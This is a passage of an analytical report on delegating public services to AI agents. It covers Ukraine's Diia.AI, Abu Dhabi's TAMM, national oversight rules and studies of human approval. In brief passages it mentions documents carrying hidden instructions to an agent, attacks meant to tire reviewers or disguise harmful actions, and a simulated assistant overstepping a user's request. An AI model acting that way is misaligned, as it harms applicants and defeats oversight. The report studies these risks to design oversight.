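Officials would set the targets, oversee high-value decisions and take over the most complex or unusual cases. Ilves and colleagues describe this as keeping humans "on the loop". For routine claims, humans would be closer to out of the loop, because nobody would be watching when the agent made its decision.

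They suggest replacing step-by-step approval with four safeguards. Agents would log the reasoning behind every decision. People could contest or override high-risk decisions as they happen. The law would make a person or institution responsible for each agent. Finally, services would publish figures on fairness, errors and quality for as long as they run.

Ilves and colleagues also ask, without answering, when human approval becomes "unnecessary overhead" and whether some departments should have to justify insisting on it. They raise, and also leave open, whether people who want a human to handle their case should wait longer or pay a charge, so that heavy demand does not make automated services unworkable. A charge would fall hardest on people whose cases the agent handles badly, since they have the most reason to ask for a person.

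The targets need careful wording. Read literally, the first target rewards approving permits, but applicants are owed a prompt and correct decision. The paper also recommends paying suppliers per transaction or per outcome. A supplier paid for each completed claim could earn as much by archiving the tenant's claim as by getting her the subsidy, unless the contract defined completion carefully.

International bodies have made similar arguments. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) envisages governments delegating processes to agents and concentrating on oversight and decisions. The World Economic Forum (2026) argues that a complete log of an agent's actions lets officials check the outcome while the agent does the transactional work. The Forum helped found Kilian's centre, so its support is not independent.

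### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Diia is Ukraine's app and website for public services. The website gained an AI assistant in September 2025, and the first service the assistant handled from start to finish was issuing income certificates. The user asks for one in the chat, and the agent fills in the data and sends the document to the user's email and personal account, according to *A year of AI-driven transformation*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. In May 2026 the ministry brought the agent to the mobile app, where it also produces proof of residence for adults and children, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026).

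For traffic fines, the agent only prepares the payment. It sends the driver the amount, the date and details of the violation, and a payment link. The driver decides whether to pay, and the agent sends a receipt after payment, Dovhaniuk reports in *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application*.

The agent's newest service involves more steps. Ukraine's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, described it in a column for 24 Канал, *От цифрового к агентивному государству* (2026). When a user asks for her credit history, the agent checks whether she can have a free report, takes her verified tax number, sends the request to the credit bureau and puts the PDF in the chat. If she has already used this year's free report, the agent tells her when she can order another. It can't yet handle requests such as "I want to open a business", which would need several services in the right order, but this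 is planned.

All these services retrieve information or take a payment. None involves deciding whether someone receives money or permission, so they are weak evidence that an agent could safely decide benefit claims.

A large number of users also does not mean that the agent completed many services. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the website's assistant, but it had delivered only a little over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). That is about three certificates for every 100 users, so most people were probably asking questions or trying it out. The ministry's later figures are much larger, but they count only users and messages. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reported that 3 million people had used the agent in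 the app in its first month, and that the website's assistant had received 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people by June.

### TAMM and the Emirati plans

TAMM is Abu Dhabi's platform for public and private services. Its AI assistant can complete many services for a customer, and a newer feature, AutoGov, handles recurring needs such as licence renewals and medical appointments without waiting for a request. According to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, users set preferences for what AutoGov automates. They therefore approve a whole class of actions once, in advance.

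The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement reports that TAMM has 3.8 million users and offers more than 1,150 services. It also reports that over 1.9 million service cases have been completed through conversational AI and that 95 per cent of requests are "resolved" through AI. The 95 per cent figure is the hardest to interpret, because a request could be a question about opening hours or an application for a permit, and a resolved request need not have been resolved correctly. The department also reports 92.5 per cent user satisfaction, but someone who doesn't know that she missed out on a payment may still be satisfied.

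The United Arab Emirates, which includes Abu Dhabi, has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 the Dubai Media Office announced that 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations would move to autonomous agents within two years. In May the cabinet approved a first list of federal services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reports that in June the minister in charge restated the target as half of federal "operations, procedures and services". Noqta (2026) reported that delivery began on 9 August under the principle "human leads, AI enables".

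That principle does not settle whether a person must approve a refusal. The percentage is ambiguous too, because issuing a certificate and assessing a disability could each count as one service. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) reports that federal bodies will be assessed on how quickly they adopt AI. This fits poorly with an approach that is supposed to judge outcomes, since a ministry could score well by automating a service that it then runs badly.

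In a smaller Emirati example of a completed service, AI in the emirate of Ajman identifies trade licences due for renewal and renews them before the business applies, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Ajman becomes the first UAE government to deploy agentic AI*. A mistaken renewal usually does less harm than a mistaken suspension, unless renewal was when an inspector would have checked, for example, a restaurant's kitchen.

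Deloitte Middle East has presented agent products to Abu Dhabi's government, but Mike Horseman, a partner at the consultancy, still recommends keeping higher-risk decisions under meaningful human oversight (Al Hammadi, 2026, *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*).

### The UK's planned trials

The UK has chosen a slower timetable. In August 2025 its technology department invited AI companies to help build an agent for GOV.UK, the government's website, over six to twelve months. The first trials would cover employment and skills, such as finding an apprenticeship. If they succeeded, the government would try other tasks, and a national rollout could begin in late 2027, according to the announcement *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (2025). When someone moves home, for example, an agent might update their driving licence, register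 them with a doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. Using the agent would be optional.

This agent would fill in forms and book appointments for the citizen, but would not decide her case for the department. She can also do some of the checking. Researchers at the government's AI Studio interviewed carers, advisers and charity workers about how people delegate tasks to one another. One lesson, Downs explains in *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, was to separate planning from doing, so that a person can inspect, change or abandon a plan before committing to it. The person moving home could approve the plan once, and the agent could then carry out every step. She could easily spot a wrong address, but would find it harder to tell if the agent had misread a rule.

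### Which tasks to delegate first

The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) offers a readiness framework for choosing where to start using agents. Governments use it to assess activities that occur across government, rather than individual departments. They compare the public value an agent could add with the complexity of using one, and favour activities with high potential and manageable complexity. They also have to identify the risks they must control before using agents at scale. The Forum warns that without such an assessment, governments may invest in the wrong places and launch pilots that never expand.

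By this logic, proof of residence makes a good first project, because many people need it and their addresses are already in a register. A disability assessment might offer more value, but it depends on medical evidence and judgement, so it would come later.

However, a task's complexity is a poor guide to the harm a mistake could cause. Suspending a restaurant's licence is simple for an agent but can be costly for the owner. A department that ranked tasks only by value and complexity might delegate suspensions early. It would need to assess separately how an agent's mistakes would affect people.

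### The harm of waiting

The best argument for delegating whole services to agents is that slow and incomplete services already hurt people. Suppose a housing office receives 10,000 rent subsidy claims a year, and each waits six weeks for an official. If 9,000 are straightforward and an agent could pay them on the first day, tenants would wait 54,000 fewer weeks in total. Some of those tenants would otherwise have borrowed money or fallen behind on the rent.

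Approval rules don't prevent this kind of harm because they apply only when an agent acts. Under Canada's rule, a person should normally confirm an action that changes a record or sends a message. Leaving a claim in a queue or failing to tell a tenant that she qualifies does neither, so it needs no confirmation. An office could follow the rule and still leave thousands of eligible people without help.

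Agents could look for these people. In Kilian's example, a child's birth would trigger both the registration and the childcare benefits, as described in GovInsider's *Agentic state vision requires an ecosystem-wide approach to data innovation and stewardship*. Ukraine has a more modest plan for Diia to suggest programmes and payments that people are entitled to, based on facts already in state registers, such as whether someone is a student. The ministry aims to launch the first such service by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026).

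The Ukrainian plan also shows a limit of the argument. A department can tell a tenant that she may qualify, at little risk, without letting an agent decide her claim. Unclaimed benefits are therefore a strong reason to use agents for outreach but a weaker reason to remove officials from decisions. Delay is a better reason to remove them, at least where claims queue because officials have to approve simple cases. An agent that decides in seconds won't shorten the wait much if a claim is missing a document or a medical report.

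### Errors that averages hide

Critics reply that checking results finds harm only after it has happened, when a wrongly refused tenant may already have lost her home. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner agree with Ilves and colleagues that occasional approvals by separate compliance units are poorly suited to agents. They propose continuous supervision, which could catch a fault sooner than a periodic audit.

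A good average can also conceal a serious problem for a small group. Suppose the housing office's agent meets the 97 per cent target, but struggles with people whose income changes from month to month:

| Claimants | Claims | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular income | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 100 | About 1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

A random sample of 200 claims would contain about six errors, which is what the office expects from an agent that is 97 per cent accurate. Only about ten of the sampled claims would come from people with irregular incomes, so an auditor could easily miss the pattern. If she checked 100 claims from that group, she would find about 40 errors. But to do that, she would need to suspect a problem there or routinely check many groups.

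Complaints are an unreliable substitute for this work. Ilves and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from appeals where rules need adjusting, but a tenant who never saw the letter about her claim will not appeal. Many people who are ill, read the language poorly or fear losing what they already receive will not appeal either. If an agent learned mainly from appeals, it would improve most for people who know how to make them.

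Citizens' own AI agents may widen this gap. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, point out that these agents can file applications and appeals at machine speed, so a department's limited capacity goes to whoever has the most effective agent. Ilves and colleagues recognise the danger of unequal access and ask whether governments should provide a basic public agent for everyone.

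Their proposal to publish fairness and error rates partly answers the critics, because a breakdown by group would expose the 40 per cent in the table. The headline figures for Diia.AI and TAMM measure use, speed and satisfaction, not errors. A department that wants to delegate a whole service would need to measure errors from the first day and sample people who received nothing as well as those who complained.

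It could also let the agent approve claims but not refuse them. The agent would pay straightforward claims by itself and send every proposed refusal to an official, so most tenants would avoid the queue and nobody would lose a subsidy through the agent's decision alone. The agent would make some wrong payments, and recovering them could cause hardship. The rule would also have to count closing a claim without paying it as a refusal.

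## How each approach would treat the same benefits agent

Imagine an agent in a housing-benefit office that receives 10,000 applications a year. It reads each application, checks whether it is complete, fetches the applicant's income records, writes to her if papers are missing, recommends an award, and closes the file if she has not replied after 30 days. The comparison below keeps the agent the same and changes only the rules. It rests on these assumptions:

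- An official sees each recommendation and decides every award. Nobody approves letters or closures unless the rules require it.
- The agent looks for empty fields and also judges whether papers are good enough, such as whether a payslip covers the right month.
- It can read income records but not change them.
- Managers chose the 30-day limit, and no regulation sets it.
- Staff can reopen a closed file in seconds, but the applicant gets no benefit for the weeks it was closed.
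- Each country's rules cover the office. In Canada it belongs to a federal department, and in Japan to a ministry that runs the agent on Gennai.

| Action | Canada's agent guide: autonomy level; approval | Singapore: capability; impact and likelihood | Australia; New South Wales | Japan | Canada's directive on decisions | Outcome checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads applications | 3; none | Managing files and data; 4 and 3, kept | On the loop; allowed | User checks the result | Covers summaries for officials | No separate check |
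| Checks completeness | 3; none if the impact is low | None specific; 2 and 4, dropped | On the loop; allowed | User checks the result | Covers judging papers, not spotting empty fields | No separate check |
| Fetches income records | 3; none | Managing files and data; 4 and 2, kept | On the loop; allowed | User searches only as far as the job requires | Covers combining sources for an official | No separate check |
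| Writes for missing papers | 3; required | Official communications; 3 and 3, kept | On the loop, or in the loop for bulk letters; allowed | Probably high-risk if nobody checks | Covers it if the agent judged what was missing | No separate check |
| Recommends an award | 1; official decides | Conversing; 3 and 3, kept | In the loop; award is human-only | User checks the law, sources and sums | Covers it | Sample for accuracy |
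| Closes silent files | 4; required | Managing files and data; 2 and 3, dropped | On or in the loop; needs approval | Report to the chief AI officer | Covers it | Sample only if closures count as results |

The Canadian levels are analogies, because the Government of Canada guide defines them only for scheduling a meeting. Making a recommendation resembles level 1, where software suggests times and a person chooses. Closing a file resembles level 4, where the software watches for changes and acts within set limits. Digital NSW leaves these limits to the agent's owner, so the New South Wales entries show one way an owner might sort the actions.

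### The assumptions behind the Singapore scores

Khoo and colleagues score risks rather than actions, so the table uses one risk from their register for each action. A full assessment would cover many more risks. Each organisation sets its own threshold under the framework. This imaginary office keeps a risk if it scores at least 3 for both impact and likelihood, or at least 4 for impact alone.

| Action | Risk | Reason for the impact score | Reason for the likelihood score |
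| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads | A document contains hidden instructions | 4: the agent could disclose another applicant's file | 3: anyone can send in a document, but the office scans them |
| Checks | The model misreads a form | 2: the applicant gets a needless letter | 4: many forms are handwritten |
| Fetches | The agent exposes sensitive data | 4: a stranger could see someone's income | 2: the agent can open only one applicant's records at a time |
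| Writes | The letter contains a false statement | 3: the applicant sends the wrong paper and waits longer | 3: templates prevent only some errors |
| Recommends | The agent invents or misstates a fact | 3: the official corrects most errors | 3: the income rules are complicated |
| Closes | The agent changes a record it should have left alone | 2: staff can reopen the file | 3: the agent sometimes misses a reply |

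An applicant can lose her benefit when the two risks that the office drops occur together. The agent misreads her form, writes to ask for a payslip she has already sent, and closes the file when she ignores the letter. If the office scored the lost benefit instead of the needless letter and the altered record, both impact scores might rise to 4 and both risks would stay in the assessment.

The recommendation's score depends on how much the office trusts its official to check it. Khoo and colleagues gave poor model alignment an impact of only 2 in their example of a research agent, partly because a person views and verifies the output. By the same reasoning, the recommendation would score 2 for impact, and the office would drop that risk too.

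### The letter

Asking for a missing payslip is a state-changing action under Canada's agent guide, because the agent sends something. Under Singapore's framework, it is an official communication. Under Canada's directive on automated decisions, it can be a step in a decision, since the agent first has to judge that the payslip is missing. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for US state and local agencies from the Urban Institute, a research organisation, has separate chapters for internal-facing and external-facing agents. The request would probably make this agent external-facing, although most of its work is internal.

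These labels lead to different controls. The Canadian approval rule requires an official to approve each letter. Singapore's register focuses on what the letter says. Its fundamental controls are to use standard templates and to get human approval for "communications on sensitive matters". The register does not define "sensitive". A request for proof of income might qualify, but a request for a clearer copy of a form probably would not.

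In Australia, whether the agent needs approval could depend on how many letters it sends at once. The Digital Transformation Agency gives mass notifications as an example of an action that needs prior approval, but it doesn't specify how many letters make a notification "mass". One letter is not a mass notification, but 400 reminders sent on the same night might be, even if the agent could have sent any one of them without approval.

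Japan's generative AI guideline comes closest to Canada's result, because its reasoning about unchecked email replies would make these letters high-risk too.

### The recommendation

The recommendation involves more judgement than any other action, and it has the lowest autonomy level because an official makes the decision. The Canadian agent guide lists recommendations among the useful things an agent can do.

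Canada's directive nonetheless covers it, since the Government of Canada scope guide lists "recommending approval or denial to an officer" among the activities the directive applies to. The two Canadian documents are consistent because one deals with whether the agent acts alone and the other with whether it influences a decision about someone.

Under EU and UK data protection law, the limits on automated decisions do not apply to the recommendation if the official is meaningfully involved. In Japan, the official would have to check the recommendation against the law and original sources, and repeat the calculation by another method. She would also have to follow the rule against building a profile of someone from several sources. An agent that combines an application with tax records could come close to breaking that rule.

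### Closing the file

The approaches differ most on the closure. Singapore's register treats it as a change to a record, and the nearest listed risk is that an agent overwrites or deletes data. The office can satisfy the fundamental control for that risk by keeping earlier versions so that staff can restore a file. A standard control calls for human approval of "destructive changes", but closing a file destroys no data, even though it leaves the applicant without a benefit.

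Australia's rules could support either prior approval or live monitoring when the agent closes a claim. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) lists entitlements among its examples of actions that need prior approval, and an applicant whose claim is closed cannot receive an entitlement unless staff reopen the claim. An agency that regarded closure as routine administration could choose live monitoring instead. However, the DTA also recommends human review at each decision point in an agent's workflow, and the 30-day limit is plainly such a point.

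Service NSW, a government agency in New South Wales, draws a similar line. According to its *How we define AI*, it uses AI to check that customers' documents are in the correct format, but does not let AI make "formal administrative decisions" that affect a person's rights. The completeness check would be a permitted use if it only looked at formats, and a closure would break the rule only if it counted as a formal decision.

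The guide for agent owners isn't binding, but New South Wales now also has mandatory rules, which require each agency to appoint an accountable official (Gliddon, 2026, *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*). Under Digital NSW's *NSW AI Operational Policy*, the AI Review Committee takes referrals of high-risk and critical-risk uses. The NSW Government would rate a chatbot that helps people apply for services as high-risk, so it would probably give the benefits agent at least that rating. The rating covers the whole agent and doesn't determine who approves a closure.

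Canada's directive covers the closure because managers chose the 30-day limit, and the scope guide includes systems that rely on criteria people developed using their own judgement. If a regulation had set the limit, the department could argue that the closure was clerical, although the applicant would lose just as much. Even then, the recommendation would bring the agent as a whole under the directive.

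Elsewhere, the result depends on whether a closure counts as a decision. If it does, EU and UK data protection law covers it because no official was involved. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, studied by the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025), also concerns individual decisions. These laws can therefore protect an applicant more against a closure than against a bad recommendation that an official accepted.

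### How the Canadian impact score could change the result

Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at impact levels III and IV. The level comes from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores risk out of 169 points. The score is effect-based, but it also depends heavily on the data a system uses. Questions about data account for 55 points, questions about the decision's effects for 52, and the type of decision for only 8.

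If the benefits agent scores 90 points, or 53 per cent, it falls in level III (51 to 75 per cent), and a person has to decide. But if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for consultation and safeguards, it can deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which is level II. The agent may then make decisions, including closures, without a person, although an applicant could still lose as much as before.

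Staff who do not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. An office that has never studied what happens to people after it closes their files could therefore score lower than one that has.

### What each approach measures

Autonomy levels measure how much an agent does without a person, so closing the claim ranks highest and the recommendation ranks lowest. Capabilities describe the kind of action, regardless of its effect on the claimant. Reading a document can therefore rank as riskier than closing a claim, because a file with hidden instructions is a serious security risk, while a changed status is easy to restore.

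Rules about responsibility identify who must answer for the agent. They barely rank its actions, because the head of housing benefits could be responsible for all six. Effect-based rules rank actions by what the applicant could lose, so the recommendation and the closure come near the top. Outcome checks measure results over many cases, so they can't rank anything until the agent has run for a while.

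Even then, the ranking depends on what the office counts. Suppose 1,200 of the 10,000 files close because the applicant did not reply, and 300 of those applicants qualified for the benefit. Officials decide the other 8,800 claims with 97 per cent accuracy, making 264 errors. If the office leaves out closures, it reports 97 per cent accuracy. If it counts the 300 as errors, accuracy falls to about 94 per cent, and closures account for more than half of the errors.

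Rystrøm and colleagues make a related criticism of existing ways to classify AI. They point out that a single risk tier can include both a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant, although the two differ in how they can be biased and who is accountable. Similarly, a "high-risk" label for the whole benefits agent covers both the closure and the harmless tagging of forms, so staff cannot use it to tell them apart.

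The numbering is also confusing because the levels measure different things. In this example, the closure is at autonomy level 4 and impact level II or III, while Singapore's main control for it is at level 0, the most important level. An office should record these levels separately and never convert one into another.

### Which approaches fit together

Most of these rules can apply to the same agent at once, because meeting the stricter one usually satisfies the looser one. If an official approves every closure, as Canada's rule requires, the office also meets Australia's requirement for a person in or on the loop. Naming an owner is compatible with all the other rules, and an office can check outcomes as well as require approvals. But it cannot require approval for a closure and also let the agent close the file alone, so an office that wants the speed of the permissive approach must choose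 which actions to use it for.

Combining approvals with Singapore's method takes more care, because the assessment leaves out official communication once an official approves every letter. The office should first list the agent's capabilities as if there were no approvals, then add the approvals. Otherwise it will not consider what happens if the official stops reading the letters.

Approvals can also weaken the protection that effect-based laws give, because the EU and UK rules on automated decisions and the US minimum practices may no longer apply once an official confirms a closure. An office in the EU, UK or US that adopts Canada's approval rule should still give applicants notice and a review.

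For this agent, a sensible combination would treat every closure as a possible refusal and send it to an official, whatever the other classifications suggest. Checking 1,200 closures a year at five minutes each would take 100 hours. If officials already spend ten minutes on each of the other 8,800 claims, or almost 1,470 hours a year, the checks would add about 7 per cent to their work.

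## Whether human approval catches an agent's mistakes

Sending every closure to an official protects tenants only if she notices which closures are wrong. Canada's approval rule, Singapore's checkpoints and Australia's live monitoring all depend on the reviewer noticing such errors. Critics argue that people who check a machine's work tend to accept it, or to overrule it in the wrong cases, and that having a reviewer makes a risky system look safe.

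Psychologists study two opposite errors in how people treat a machine's output. Automation bias leads people to rely on it too much, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject it even when the evidence shows that it is better than human judgement. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on software, and people who have to answer to others for their decisions show less automation bias.

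### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. He found three approaches to oversight and argues that none gives reliable protection:

- Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone. An agency can get around this by having an official sign each decision without examining it.
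- Others let officials depart from the software's advice, but people are bad at telling which advice is wrong. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were.
- The strictest policies demand "meaningful" oversight by someone who can override the software, understands it and weighs all the relevant information. Yet explaining an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

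Green sees a contradiction behind these results. Agencies usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, which can be harder than doing the original task. He also objects that oversight policies reassure the public about flawed systems and shift blame from the leaders who chose those systems to front-line officials.

Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check in advance. An official can often check an agent's work against the file, for example by seeing whether it already contains the payslip the agent is about to request. Human approval should therefore catch an agent's clerical mistakes more reliably than errors in risk scores, as long as the official has time to open the file.

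Green wants governments to keep overseeing algorithms. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in a written report, with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then publish the report, and could not use the algorithm until a public review had approved it.

Green would let software do most of the deciding when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. He would have people decide without the software if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. His proposal is therefore looser than Canada's approval rule in the first case and stricter in the second.

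A housing office could use old claims to produce the evidence he asks for. It might take 200 claims whose correct outcomes are known and prepare recommendations that include 20 mistakes. Some officials would decide the claims with the recommendations and others without. The office would learn how many of the 20 mistakes its officials catch, and whether they decide better or worse with the recommendations than without them.

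### Experiments with officials and professionals

Experiments don't always find automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants judged teachers' performance using a prediction that contradicted other evidence, and the researchers attributed the prediction to either an algorithm or a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, though they may still have checked predictions from both poorly.

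In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. One group worked alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI model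 that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but those professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Without AI, participants favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair model, while participants using the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

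These professionals often rejected the models' advice, however. Even when a model's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. They departed from it partly to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. But the experiment had no group in which a model decided alone, and the generic model would presumably have favoured men more strongly if people had not been able to reject its advice.

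HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's choices followed biased advice. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Their bias fell by 13 per cent when they began with a test of their unconscious associations.

These results make the rejection rate a poor measure of how well a benefits office reviews an agent's proposals. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with software as a sign that nobody is really deciding. But an official who rejects a fifth of an agent's proposals might be catching its mistakes or turning down claimants she distrusts. The office can tell which only by checking whether her rejections were right.

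### How people supervise agents

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programmers. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are probably harmless, so users could accept that many even if they read every one. But the company also reports that reviewers tire over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

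Some users turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the approval request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files, so the user could not make an informed choice.

Attackers could exploit these habits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

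People also find some mistakes much harder to notice than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors. Participants readily identified errors that caused visible failures, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the error and remained highly confident. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one person described checking at first and then deciding, "Okay, I can offload this. Let it do it."

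A wrongly closed claim is like the faulty code that passed its checks, because the system accepts the change, the file looks complete and no error message appears.

The clearest figures on unwanted actions come from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In this experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants controlled the agent in one of three ways:

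| Method | People | Average requests per person | Unwanted actions blocked | Average time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Set standing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Standing rules could have settled these questions before the agent started. But in 114 of 140 rules, participants told the agent to ask them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so an office could not use its reviewers' confidence to judge whether approval was working.

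Participants were more cautious when more was at stake. Among those asked to approve each action, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Officials might be more careful than people in a simulation with nothing to lose, but they would face harder cases. Yan's participants could judge each action from a short description, whereas an official would have to check the file to see that the agent had misread a payslip.

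People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic research reported by Blockchain News found that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. Many seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures don't measure whether they step in before harm is done. This matters more for a letter that has already been posted than for code that a programmer can restore.

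Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents also makes reviewers worse at spotting mistakes. Officials who no longer assess claims themselves lose practice in the judgement they need to recognise a bad assessment, and new staff may never develop it. Their position paper draws on studies of other automated systems, and nobody has yet measured this effect in officials who supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial tasks.

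### How approval scales with volume

Suppose a large benefits office makes these assumptions about its agent:

- The agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and 20 per cent need approval.
- A proper review takes three minutes, because the official has to open the file.
- Each official can review for five hours a day.
- Of the actions that need approval, 2 per cent are wrong.
- Officials catch 60 per cent of those, about the rate in Yan's study when people approved every action.

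The office needs two officials. If the agent's volume grows tenfold, the office can hire 18 more or ask the same two to work faster, which leaves them 18 seconds per review. That is longer than the eight seconds Yan's participants took but too short to open a file, so the last column is based on the assumption that officials catch only 20 per cent of the mistakes.

| | 1,000 actions, 2 officials | 10,000 actions, 20 officials | 10,000 actions, 2 officials |
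| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews per day | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Time per review | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Wrong actions per day | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Caught per day | 2.4 | 24 | 8 |
| Approved by mistake per day | 1.6 | 16 | 32 |
| Approved by mistake in 250 working days | 400 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

With enough staff, mistakes grow in proportion to the work, but without them, ten times the work produces 20 times as many mistakes, all approved by an official. The table leaves out any mistakes among the 80 per cent of actions that nobody reviews.

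Reviewers also block correct actions. In Yan's study, the people who had to review every action let about 94 per cent of the necessary ones proceed. At that rate, the two officials in the first column would block about 12 correct actions a day while catching two or three wrong ones. Blocking a correct action could delay someone's claim, so the office would need a quick way to reconsider blocked actions.

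### Fewer and better checkpoints

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and calculates that sending her more actions to review can make a system less safe once she tires. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not a study of real reviewers.

The two officials at the benefits office could spend three minutes on each of 200 actions and let the other 1,800 proceed unchecked. They would catch more than the eight mistakes they would find by skimming all 2,000 only if those 200 included at least 14 of the 40 wrong actions. A random selection would include about four. Checking fewer actions therefore helps only if the office can predict fairly well which ones are wrong.

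Software can help with the selection. Anthropic built a filter that reviews a coding agent's actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. It wrongly stopped 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The company warns that it can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The filter checks for actions that exceed the user's request, so it would probably not catch an agent misreading a payslip.

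Selecting the right actions for human review also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Yan's study, the model's selection saved participants work but didn't improve their judgement. The model referred all seven unwanted actions to them and only three of the 11 necessary ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with eight for participants asked to approve every action, but still approved 46 per cent of the unwanted actions.

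The content of an approval request may matter as much as the number of requests. If a request reads only "Change status to inactive", an official has little reason to stop. It would be more useful if it included the fact that the tenant will receive no subsidy and that the agent wrote to only one of the two addresses on file. The official would then have a visible warning of a mistake that would otherwise be hidden. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment noticed warnings of this kind, but the experiment did not test this remedy.

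Approval requests can offer officials more choices than approve or reject. The Singapore Consensus lists reviewing an agent's plan before it starts, changing a proposed action and redirecting the agent partway through. For example, an official could correct the address on a letter and let the agent send it again.

### Testing reviewers and keeping them in practice

Asking people to reach a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion has better experimental support. Green cites studies in which this improved the results. But the official then does much of the work the agent was supposed to save, so an office would probably reserve this method for proposed refusals and a sample of other cases.

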